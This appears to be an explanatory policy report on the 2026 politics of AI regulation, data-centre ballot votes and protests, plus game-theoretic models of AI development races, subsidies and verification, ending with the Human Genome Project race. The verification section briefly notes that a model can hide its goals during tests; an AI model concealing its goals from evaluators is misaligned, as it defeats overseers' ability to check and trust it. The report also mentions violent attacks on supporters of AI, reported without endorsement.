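California's SB 813 offers another way to get inspectors. In the version state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, state-approved private organisations would certify AI models, and certified developers would gain some protection if sued over harm. The state would not have to hire large numbers of engineers at Silicon Valley salaries. But developers could decline certification and accept the legal risk, and certifiers would have a reason to be lenient because they would be competing for developers' business. By contrast, Hibbard's inspectors would have worked for the government and could have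 refused a licence.

### A summer of alarm and no federal vote

The break-ins of July 2026 made senators of both parties more willing to consider a strong federal law. In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would have let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws. The next day, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill.

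Two weeks later the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). According to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026), the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. The alarm had led senators to write bills that would have seemed extreme a year earlier, but they had only a few working days left before the campaign.

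On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) instead signed an accord that the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police" AI development. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. California's vetoed bill would also have required outside auditors, but it would have let the attorney general sue. Public alarm probably helped to produce the accord, since Trump had called the danger a hoax and had little other reason to sign. The accord may also have given politicians something to show worried voters without passing a law.

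### Two networks and 65 candidates

The two sides opposed each other most directly in the 2026 elections. Each had a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. These figures come from Bloomberg's tally, which NDTV Profit published. Public First supplied its own spending total, and two races involving Leading the Future's candidates were still undecided.

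| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter rules | Light national rules |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates held safe seats. If, for example, 38 of the 48 would have won without help, the network won only three of the ten races in which its money could have mattered. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found, from federal records up to late October, that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. They had spent far more in the primaries, where a party's voters choose its candidate.

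More than two-fifths of the primary money went into one contest, the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent nearly twice as much, about $15 million, to help him. Bores lost, but Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The district's voters therefore did not reject regulation.

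Leading the Future presumably hoped the defeat would frighten other legislators, but the defeat also provoked a backlash inside the industry. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already given the network $25 million, but dropped plans to give another $25 million after many of his employees objected. The network's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, said in October that he would not give again. By then Sam Altman was saying AI money in politics was clearly not working.

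In the general election, the candidate the industry spent the most to support in a competitive race also lost. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

Even candidates who win may disappoint their backers. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the network's donors opposed. But a network needs fewer allies to block a law than to pass one. Leading the Future's spokesman noted that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

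Supporters of regulation will now have experienced sponsors in Congress. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law, won House seats with Public First's help. Both have negotiated technical rules with companies, which few other new members will have done.

### How much AI decided the election

The best-known evidence that AI mattered is the exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. But when the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan's firm, Cygnal, asked people what had driven their votes, AI was the least common answer, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In Wisconsin, a pre-election Marquette University poll found strong opposition to data centres, but voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy (The Free Press Journal, *How Backlash Against AI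 Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*).

Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Hardly anyone had voted because of AI, yet many people wanted Congress to be tough on it. A legislator can therefore please voters by supporting an AI rule, but few of them would notice if a committee later weakened it.

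Democrats did well across the country, helped by voters' anger over prices, so it is hard to isolate the effect of AI on individual races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) lists candidates who campaigned on unease about data centres and won, including Gina Hinojosa, the next governor of Texas, and Senator-elect Sherrod Brown in Ohio.

In a tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either of the two networks lost. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI, the Republicans backed by Public First should have escaped the worst of the defeat. This suggests that party mattered a good deal more than AI, though the test is rough because few voters know which super PAC supports a candidate.

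### What voters did to data centres

The local votes on data centres are easier to interpret, since each was on a single subject. Trackers report different totals because they counted different kinds of measure and stopped at different times. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists 41 measures in ten states, and new limits or requirements won in 40 of those votes. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that counted 44 restrictive measures, 21 of them in Ohio. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people.

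Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of these measures began as citizens' initiatives, and that 77% of voters across the contests rejected development. It also cites an estimate from Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. Even if the true ratio was much lower, the industry's spending helped it very little once people were paying attention.

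The most common measure limited how much electricity a data centre could draw, usually to 25 megawatts. Some measures only paused construction, for 180 days, for example. Others required officials to get voters' approval before allowing a project. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that voters in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard passed outright bans with 76% and 77% of the vote. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that one measure in Kansas placed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and that only another public vote can lift the ban.

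A 25-megawatt limit would stop only the enormous sites that developers now prefer, and a developer could still train a very large model within it. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so a building at the limit could hold nearly 18,000 of them. Running at full rated speed, they would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 65 days, though in practice it would take roughly four to six months.

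The measures may not slow construction much either. State law often protects projects that already have approval. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* claims, without giving a source, that more than 300 earlier local bans had delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expected 38 gigawatts to come into use by 2027. National Law Review adds that existing sites may command higher rents if new ones become harder to build.

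Electricity bills explain much of the anger. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, told Capital B that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres when he spoke to them at their doors. In Ohio, a poll found that 57% of adults supported legal restrictions and limits on power use. Keith Durkin, who directs the institute behind the poll, said that worry about bills and the power grid was equally strong in cities, suburbs and farming areas. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said voters felt that the world was spinning faster and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about any one thing AI had done. People who feel that way might join a movement about the design of machines, though a limit on power use would not give them the control they want.

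### Small marches and some violence

Protests for a pause in AI development have been much smaller. Marches drew hundreds of people in London and about 150 in San Francisco. Even at the Tea Party's estimated 12.6 votes per protester, the San Francisco march would have moved fewer than 2,000 votes.

Opponents of a data centre can often put the project to a vote on a local ballot. There is no such vote on pausing AI development, so supporters of a pause march to company offices.

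A few activists have tried disruption. Members of Stop AI, a small group in San Francisco, repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police arrested several of them. In September 2025, protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, but neither company stopped its work.

There has also been violence. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers". Later that week a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old suspect. Nobody was hurt in either attack. PauseAI condemned the attack on Altman.

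Nobody seems to have measured whether these acts changed support for AI rules. Experiments on climate and animal-rights groups suggest that radical tactics can make moderate groups more attractive, but the participants read about property damage and disruption, not attempts to kill people. Gunfire also gives officials a reason to meet constituents less often, which would hurt campaigns that depend on those meetings.

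### Consultations, and campaigns in Britain and the EU

Governments also ask people directly what they think. Researchers who compared consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia in 2025 found that far fewer than 1% of people took part in any of them. Officials did little to attract a wider range of people and showed few signs of changing their plans in response. When the White House sought comments on its national AI plan that year, it received about 10,000, or roughly one for every 34,000 residents.

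This is evidence that officials can ignore the few people who reply to a consultation, who tend to have a professional interest, but not that they can ignore 77% of a town's voters. Officials face no penalty for disregarding consultations, so a movement would be unwise to spend much of its effort responding to them.

British campaigners have won more support from legislators than from ministers. By December 2025, more than 100 members of both houses of Parliament had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The governing Labour Party had promised binding regulation of the developers of such systems in its 2024 manifesto but had still not introduced a bill. The government controls most of Parliament's timetable, so a hundred sympathetic members can embarrass ministers but can hardly ever pass a law that ministers do not want.

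In Brussels, the pressure came mainly from organisations that lobbied officials and members of the European Parliament directly. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act concentrated on particular uses of AI, and the Future of Life Institute was among the groups that argued for covering general-purpose models as well. In late 2023, after lobbying by European start-ups, France, Germany and Italy tried to leave these models to voluntary codes, but the Parliament refused and the final law included binding duties. ChatGPT came out while the law was being negotiated, and it would have made the original text look outdated even without lobbying. But the Institute and its allies had a workable demand ready when legislators needed one, and the law comes closer to regulating design than anything an American state has passed.

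### Telling the causes apart

California and New York passed their laws before the break-ins of July 2026 and the Democratic victories that November, so those events cannot have caused them, though Democrats already controlled both states. Campaign groups wrote or sponsored the bills, and it is hard to see who else would have brought them forward. The groups had less control over the content, and the final versions required little that the leading companies had not already promised to do.

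Company lobbying can look like a popular movement. Money from the technology industry helped pay for both networks, so their advertisements to voters were part of a dispute between rival developers as well as one about safety.

Local anger best explains the data-centre votes, and party affiliation best explains most of the congressional results. The national safety groups did not need to organise in Urbana, and their main demands were not on its ballot. They now have an opportunity because the representatives of people who were angry about data centres feel obliged to do something about AI.

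### Congress since the election

Those representatives take office in January 2027. In the meantime, the outgoing Congress has passed a bill that would make data centres easier to build. The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 votes to 33, and the House followed on 1 December by 249 to 176, according to Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026). The White House's *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026) said the bill was on its way to Trump.

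The act covers pipelines, mines and power lines as well as data centres. Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026) reports that it sets a two-year timeline for major environmental reviews and gives opponents 150 days to bring many kinds of legal challenge. It also directs the federal energy regulator to make large data centres pay for the power lines and other equipment they need. Senator Ed Markey called it a "greased-up slip n' slide" for data centres. Senators introduced it in September, before the election, so it was not a response to the result, but 46 House Democrats voted for it a month after voters had made their views clear. The act may be a reasonable answer for households worried about their electricity bills.

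Congress may also restrict chip sales to China. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders of both parties had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. One is the Chip Security Act, the bill on locating exported chips. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure. Since then, Nvidia's chief executive had briefly lost his job over a scandal involving a suspected Chinese spy, and senators had questioned him on national television. The change fits Culpepper's theory that business loses power when the public is watching, but the spy scandal was the main cause.

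The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, is the bill closest to Hibbard's plan. It would require independent audits and incident reports from developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Crowell & Moring note that the commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development or internal use in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power would have covered OpenAI's agents while they were still in testing, if someone had recognised the risk in time.

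The act's treatment of state laws has changed since the election. An earlier draft would have overridden some of them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who plans to reintroduce his own safety bill, told a panel that three years is "a lifetime in AI". On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would leave stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would also make developers disclose and audit work on AI that helps to build its successors. This is the clearest sign so far that the election affected a rule closely related to AI design. But Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

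Other members want to go further. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants to ban self-improving models and superintelligence. More than two dozen House members of both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety, which intends to help write bills and respond quickly to accidents. Some incoming committee chairs have been lobbying against a special committee on AI because it would take work away from their committees.

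Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. If they all agreed on a bill, they would still need four Republican senators to bring it to a vote. If Trump then vetoed it, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House to override him.

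## When public funding lets the safer developer win: the models

In 2005 Hibbard asked for "public research and development support to help regulated efforts out-compete any outlaw efforts". He expected that chip controls and police informers would already have weakened the outlaws. He did not claim that a government could outspend every company that builds AI legally.

Today's leading developers are lawful companies. If a rule binds all of them equally, each bears much the same cost, and nobody needs a subsidy to keep up. Subsidies matter when one developer takes more care than the law requires, or when a competitor works in a country without such a law. That competitor can buy chips openly, advertise for staff and sell its products, so outspending it would be far harder for a government than outspending a project that has to hide its computers.

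### How much more a careful project must spend

A simple condition, meant as an illustration and not a finding, shows how much more a careful project needs in resources to keep up with a careless rival. Suppose a project's speed equals its resources, R, raised to the power a, and safety work reduces that speed by a share s. The careful project moves at (1 − s) × R^a, while the rival loses no speed. The careful project keeps up if its resources are at least (1 − s)^(−1/a) times the rival's.

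If a is 1, doubling the resources doubles the speed. If a is 0.5, a project must quadruple its resources to double its speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses 0.5 for research computing, which is an assumption rather than a measurement. The last two columns of the table show the results when enforcement takes away nine tenths of the rival's resources.

| Speed lost to safety | Multiple of rival's resources, a = 1 | Multiple, a = 0.5 | Multiple of rival's original resources after enforcement, a = 1 | After enforcement, a = 0.5 |
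|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.23 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

At a safety cost of 20%, a government backing the careful project against a lawful company must fund it at 25% to 56% more than the company spends. Against an outlaw that has lost nine tenths of its resources, the careful project needs about an eighth to a sixth of what the outlaw started with. Hibbard's plan therefore depends mainly on enforcement, and the subsidy can be modest.

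The safer developer could still lose if an outlaw finds a way to do the same research with a tenth of the computing, which would cancel the effect of enforcement. It could also lose if nobody knows how to make a machine safe, as Yudkowsky believed, because the safety cost would then be close to 100% and no budget would be large enough.

A careful project may also need less than full parity. In Gan's model, the computing available to each company doubles every six months, which reduces the effect of lost speed. By its formulas, a company that gives up 20% of its speed finishes in 20.6 months instead of 18. If it has two competitors that finish on time, its chance of winning the commercial prize falls from 33% to about 29%. The condition in the table matters most when the first company to finish wins everything.

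### Why a lead makes safety affordable

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety competing teams would sacrifice to finish first. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its machine causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its chosen safety level. Teams also feel enmity, e, which is 0 if they don't mind who wins and 1 if a competitor's success would be as bad for them as a disaster.

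Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. The table applies the paper's formulas to μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if teams know no capabilities | If each knows its own | If each knows everyone's |
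|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge makes disaster more likely because a team that learns it is weak, or that a competitor is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. Fewer teams and less enmity make disaster less likely in every row. (With a larger μ, more teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability.) These results support a government project of the sort Hibbard sketched if it brings competing teams together, but not if it adds another competitor.

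The model does not include subsidies, but a subsidy could change the size of the leading team's lead. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by e. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%. A grant that widens the lead to 0.6 cuts that chance to 40%, while one that helps the runner-up close the gap to 0.1 raises it to 90%. Someone who funds a trailing developer because it seems more responsible could therefore make the leader more reckless. But all the teams in this model have the same motives, so it does not cover the case where a careful team overtakes a careless one.

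### When a race needs a rule

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who copy whichever strategy earns more. A careful developer works at speed 1 and a careless one at a higher speed, v. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a careless winner loses everything with probability p, the risk of disaster.

A careful developer shares the prize with a careful competitor and gets nothing against a careless one. A careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful competitor and shares it with a careless one, so it wins three times as much on average if the two kinds of competitor are equally likely. It also finishes v times as fast. Care therefore spreads only if 3v(1 − p) is below 1, which means that p exceeds 1 − 1/(3v). For developers as a group, the comparison is between all being careful and all being careless, so the factor of three disappears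 and care is better once p exceeds 1 − 1/v.

If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 78% and 33%. Between them, developers face a dilemma in which all of them would be better off careful, but imitation makes them careless. Above 78%, they are careful even without a safety rule, and below 33%, such a rule reduces the total benefit.

If safety precautions slow a developer by a fraction s, a careless developer is v = 1/(1 − s) times as fast as a careful one, so the lower threshold, 1 − 1/v, equals s. When precautions slow a developer by 20%, care is worth it for the group once the risk of disaster passes 20%, but developers don't choose it without a subsidy until the risk passes 73%. A subsidy that restored the careful developer's lost speed would close this gap, because carelessness would then bring no speed advantage and even a small risk would be a reason to avoid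 it.

A 20% chance of disaster is acceptable here only because disaster means just that the developer loses its winnings. Han and colleagues report the same results when the damage spreads to the other developers, and similar results with more than two competitors. Neither version counts harm to people outside the race. The conclusions change if the prize is so distant that income from each step matters more than the prize. Careful strategies then do better without help, and in some conditions encouraging risk is beneficial.

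### Rewards against penalties

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) later modelled careful developers who could influence their competitors' speed. They could slow a careless competitor, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate, or reward a careful one by sharing staff and knowledge, which would speed it up. Either action also slows the developer that takes it. The table gives the risk above which the strategy gains ground against carelessness when v is 1.5 and the race has 100 steps. In the formulas, W is the number of steps, r the number of rounds the slowed race lasts, g the speed a reward adds, and k the speed the giver loses.

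| Policy | Threshold | With v = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − 1/(3v) | 78% |
| Slow the competitor by 1, at a cost of 1 | 1 − 1/(v + 2W/r) | 60% |
| Stop the competitor, at equal cost | 1 − 1/v | 33% |
| Reward of 1, at a cost of 1 | 1 − (1 + g − k)/(3v) | 78% |
| Reward of 3, at a cost of 1.5 | 1 − (1 + g − k)/(3v) | 44% |

A penalty works even when it hurts the punisher as much as the culprit, whereas a reward has to add more speed than the giver loses. Rewards also suffer from freeloading, because a careful developer does best by accepting help and giving none. But where the risk is low enough that speed benefits everyone, an efficient penalty still suppresses speed, while a reward does not. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are safer when the risk is unknown, and that penalties are stronger when it is known to be high. Hibbard put the risk without a public movement close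 to 1, so by his estimate penalties matter more.

The kind of penalty also matters. Occasionally catching careless developers and taking their earnings for that round did not change these results, because the final prize is so much larger. Only penalties that slowed developers down deterred them. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation looks more like losing a round's earnings than being slowed down.

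In the model, only another careful developer can provide these rewards, so a careful developer that faces a careless competitor alone gets none. Hibbard wanted the government to subsidize the careful developer in exactly that case, with taxpayers paying instead of another developer.

### Cheaper computing

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied subsidies directly. In their model, developers buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Performance is B × (computing for performance)^β, and the odds of avoiding a disaster are A × (computing for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more powerful.

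If all developers are alike, cheaper computing for everyone reduces safety when θ is greater than α/β and increases it when θ is smaller. For example, let α and β both be 0.5, and suppose each of two developers has 4-to-1 odds of avoiding a disaster, so the chance that both avoid one is 64%. Now each doubles its computing for both safety and performance. If θ is 2, the chance falls to about 55%, because the added performance increases the risk more than the added safety work reduces it. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to about 68%. Nobody knows the true value of θ for advanced AI, so a general computing subsidy could either increase or reduce safety.

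Unless θ is low, a small subsidy for one developer lowers safety by intensifying the race. A large enough subsidy brings the chance of disaster as close to zero as the government likes, because competitors can no longer keep up and the favoured developer can spend its subsidised computing on safety. This result is the best support for Hibbard's hope in any of the models, but it assumes that the developer wants only to win. A developer that also wants powerful AI sooner, for its own sake, might keep spending the subsidy on performance.

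If the government cannot afford an overwhelming subsidy, it has to decide which developer to subsidise, if any. In Jensen and colleagues' examples, one developer gets twice the performance from the same amount of computing, and the subsidy halves the price of computing. When the safety cost is fairly high, subsidising the stronger developer is better than subsidising the weaker one, because closing the gap between them leads both to neglect safety. When the safety cost is very high, it is best to subsidise neither.

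The model supports giving public money to the more safety-conscious developer only in special cases. It does so if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its competitor does, and if only the winner can cause a disaster. This can fail if their beliefs are closer, or if the loser can cause a disaster too. If the developers differ instead in how much they fear a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the less fearful one, because the more fearful one gives up less safety when it falls behind and so needs the help less.

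Jensen and colleagues could not solve their equations exactly. They tested each claim by computer at many chosen values, so a claim could still fail at values between the ones they tested.

### When the whole race speeds up

A rival may respond to a subsidy by raising more money. In the illustration above with a = 0.5, suppose the government has funded the careful project enough to match the careless company's speed, and the company then doubles its spending. The government must double the careful project's resources to keep them level. Both projects are then 41% faster, neither is ahead, and everyone has less time to study safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly objects to national programmes because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

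In Gan's model, three competing companies respond to one another as each chooses how much of its computing to use for making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Gan takes the starting figures, an 18-month race and a 75% chance of catastrophe, from an example by the AI Futures Project. If one rule set the same pace for all three, the race would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. If only one company slowed to that pace, the chance would fall to 57%.

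Money for safety research helps less than one might expect, because companies respond to safety improvements by racing faster. When every company has to raise the share of computing it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, companies raise the share they devote to capability from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. If better methods make safety research 25% more productive, the chance falls to 66%, but it would have fallen to 63% if the companies had kept their old pace. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancels only 26% to 34% of the gain, so the research is still worth funding.

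The chance of catastrophe rises with the number of companies, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. A new public laboratory that behaved like the companies would be one more competitor, but a laboratory that did not want the commercial prize would not have to behave like them.

All these figures describe an invented scenario. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule still cuts it to about 4%, so its advantage does not depend on assuming the higher risk. But if the starting risk is below about 12%, or the race takes less than about 13 months, the model cannot reproduce the pace it assumes.

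Gan also shows that much depends on who can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that only the winner could, so it was enough for a careful team to finish first. If a careless company can cause a disaster even when it loses, a careful winner protects people only if it can then stop the others. Hibbard expected the winner to do this by helping to find the outlaws.

### Whether a great danger restrains anyone

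The models give different results for what happens when everyone knows that the danger is extreme. In Han and colleagues' model, developers become careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that they race however large the catastrophe would be. If a competitor will build the machine anyway, and is just as likely to cause a disaster with it, a developer that holds back faces the same danger and also loses the prize.

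*Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds a middle case in which the risk is high relative to profits, and firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot see each other clearly, they fall into a war of attrition, in which each keeps going and waits for the other to give up. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, because the teams in their model learn how strong their competitors are but have no way to agree on a halt. A firm that can see its rival stop can safely stop too. Public money for monitoring might therefore do more good than the same money spent on speed.

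Better safety research may not end a race by itself. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Even if safety research advances almost as fast as development can, racing remains a possible equilibrium. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium. Its model assumes that more safety means less capability, and countries choose between pausing and racing at a 15% risk of catastrophe.

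*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money, but built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The study attributes unsafe choices partly to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, and not just to a taste for risk. This casts some doubt on the idea that a heavily subsidised leader will make its competitors give up, because some may become more reckless first. But the participants were risking only a payment, so they may not have behaved as a company would when risking everyone's lives.

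### Adding the public to the models

Several recent models include users and journalists. Users can refuse unsafe products, which gives developers a reason to be careful even without a subsidy. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who investigate developers, acting as a "soft" regulator. It builds on an earlier result that safe development required users to trust developers only where regulators were effective. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) explores the same idea.

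That result looks fragile. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models played the developers, regulators and users. Incentives worked when users trusted the system fully, but conditional trust could weaken cooperation, and the outcome depended partly on which language model was used. Studies also define trust differently. Earlier work treated it as adopting a product, while *Trust or Check?* (2026) treats it as checking a product less often. That paper also warns that, without the right safeguards, companies can shift more and more risk onto users.

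An educated public might help here by buying from careful developers, a possibility Hibbard did not stress. But customers cannot influence an outlaw or a company's internal tests this way.

### Paying only for safety that someone can check

A grant for safety research can end up paying for capability. Suppose a company spends $100 million, including $20 million on safety, and a government gives it another $10 million for safety. The company can spend the grant as promised, move $10 million of its own money from safety to capability, and still show auditors $20 million of safety work. Its capability spending has then risen by the full amount of the grant. A grant condition therefore has to cover the company's total safety effort, not just its use of the public money.

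The condition also needs an inspector who can tell when a company breaks it. Suppose a developer would save $200 million by faking its safety work, and would lose a $1 billion subsidy if caught. Faking pays unless the chance of detection is at least 20%. An additional $1 billion fine lowers that threshold to 10%. If inspectors can never detect faking, no subsidy or fine can deter it, and a bigger subsidy attracts more cheats.

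A machine's goals are hardest to detect because a model can hide them during tests, as *Position* (2026) also argues. A government could instead ask for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and check that the developer follows it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers such checks feasible in principle, but the tools are generally immature. If inspections had to start soon, inspectors would probably need to read the developer's code. Confirming that a developer follows its safety case also doesn't show that the argument is sound.

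Some conditions are easier to check. If a government required the companies it funds to publish their discoveries, it could see at once whether they had complied. In Gan's model, if all companies published every advance in capability immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. But outlaws and foreign competitors could also read the discoveries, and a company could keep its best work private.

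A funder could also specify how a company divides its computing. Gan finds that if every company devoted 25% of its computing to safety and a common rule set the share for capability, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%, compared with 54% under the safety requirement alone. But someone has to decide which research counts as safety. For example, training a chatbot to follow instructions reliably makes it safer in some ways but also easier to sell.

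Governments can also raise safety without subsidies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that audits and fines lead developers to invest more in safety at no extra public cost, though they reduce the profits from adopting AI and may slow its spread. Both still need inspectors who can tell whether a machine is safe.

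## What public programmes can buy

In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced that his new company, Celera, would read the whole human genome within three years for $300 million. The US government and a British charity, the Wellcome Trust, were already paying for the same work through the Human Genome Project, which had begun in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005. The American share alone had a budget of $3 billion. By the time of Venter's announcement, the project had spent $1 billion and read about 4% of the genome, according to Lambright's *Managing “Big Science”* (2002). What followed is a fair test of whether public money can help a project that serves everybody keep up with one that serves its owners.

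### The genome race

The public and private budgets were closer than they looked, because the public project's $3 billion also paid for maps, new technology and the genomes of other species. NHGRI, the US government's genome institute, estimates that the project's first draft cost about $300 million worldwide. Lambright found that Celera spent roughly as much on its own, so the public project only had to match the spending of an ordinary company.

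Within three days of the announcement, the Wellcome Trust doubled its support for its laboratory near Cambridge to $330 million. Francis Collins, who led the American effort, moved most of the money to five laboratories, which ended up doing 85% of the work. He also changed the project's goal to publishing a rough draft covering 90% of the genome first and filling in the rest later.

| When | The public project's target |
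|---|---|
| Before Celera | Finished genome by 2005 |
| Autumn 1998 | Draft by the end of 2001, finished genome by 2003 |
| March 1999 | Draft by spring 2000 |
| What happened | Draft in June 2000, finished genome in April 2003 |

The last change surprised Celera because the company was still aiming for 2001, according to an insider's account published by the National Academies.

Some of this would have happened anyway. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos recall in *The Human Genome Project* that several laboratory heads had wanted to speed up since the mid-1990s, and much faster machines went on sale in 1998. Progress Educational Trust's *Human Genome Project ahead of schedule* reports that the project's leaders credited their efficient pilot phase for the 1999 change. But according to Time's *Racing To Map Our DNA*, Mark Guyer, an official at the genome institute, admitted that the early draft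 "would not have happened had it not been for the Celera announcement". The draft probably came when it did because of Celera, and the faster machines probably explain much of the rest.

Both sides bought those machines from the same manufacturer, whose parent company also owned Celera. The parent company's president said, "We set off an arms race and we were in the arms business." A government that tried to match the leading AI developers would likewise pay much of its money to Nvidia, which also sells to those developers.

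President Bill Clinton declared a tie at the White House on 26 June 2000. He had told his science adviser to make the two sides work together, and an official had negotiated what would count as finishing. Venter shared the credit and left Celera in early 2002, as it turned towards making drugs. The public project continued and finished two years early, having cost the United States about $2.7 billion.

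The public Human Genome Project's most valuable decision was to give its results away. From 1996 its laboratories had to publish the DNA they sequenced within 24 hours. This helped Celera, which could use the public data while keeping its own, and critics said the company could not have finished in three years otherwise (yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*). But it also prevented Celera from owning the genome for long. Between 2001 and 2003 the company controlled commercial use of 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced, about 6% of the total, and everyone knew that this control would end when the public project sequenced them.

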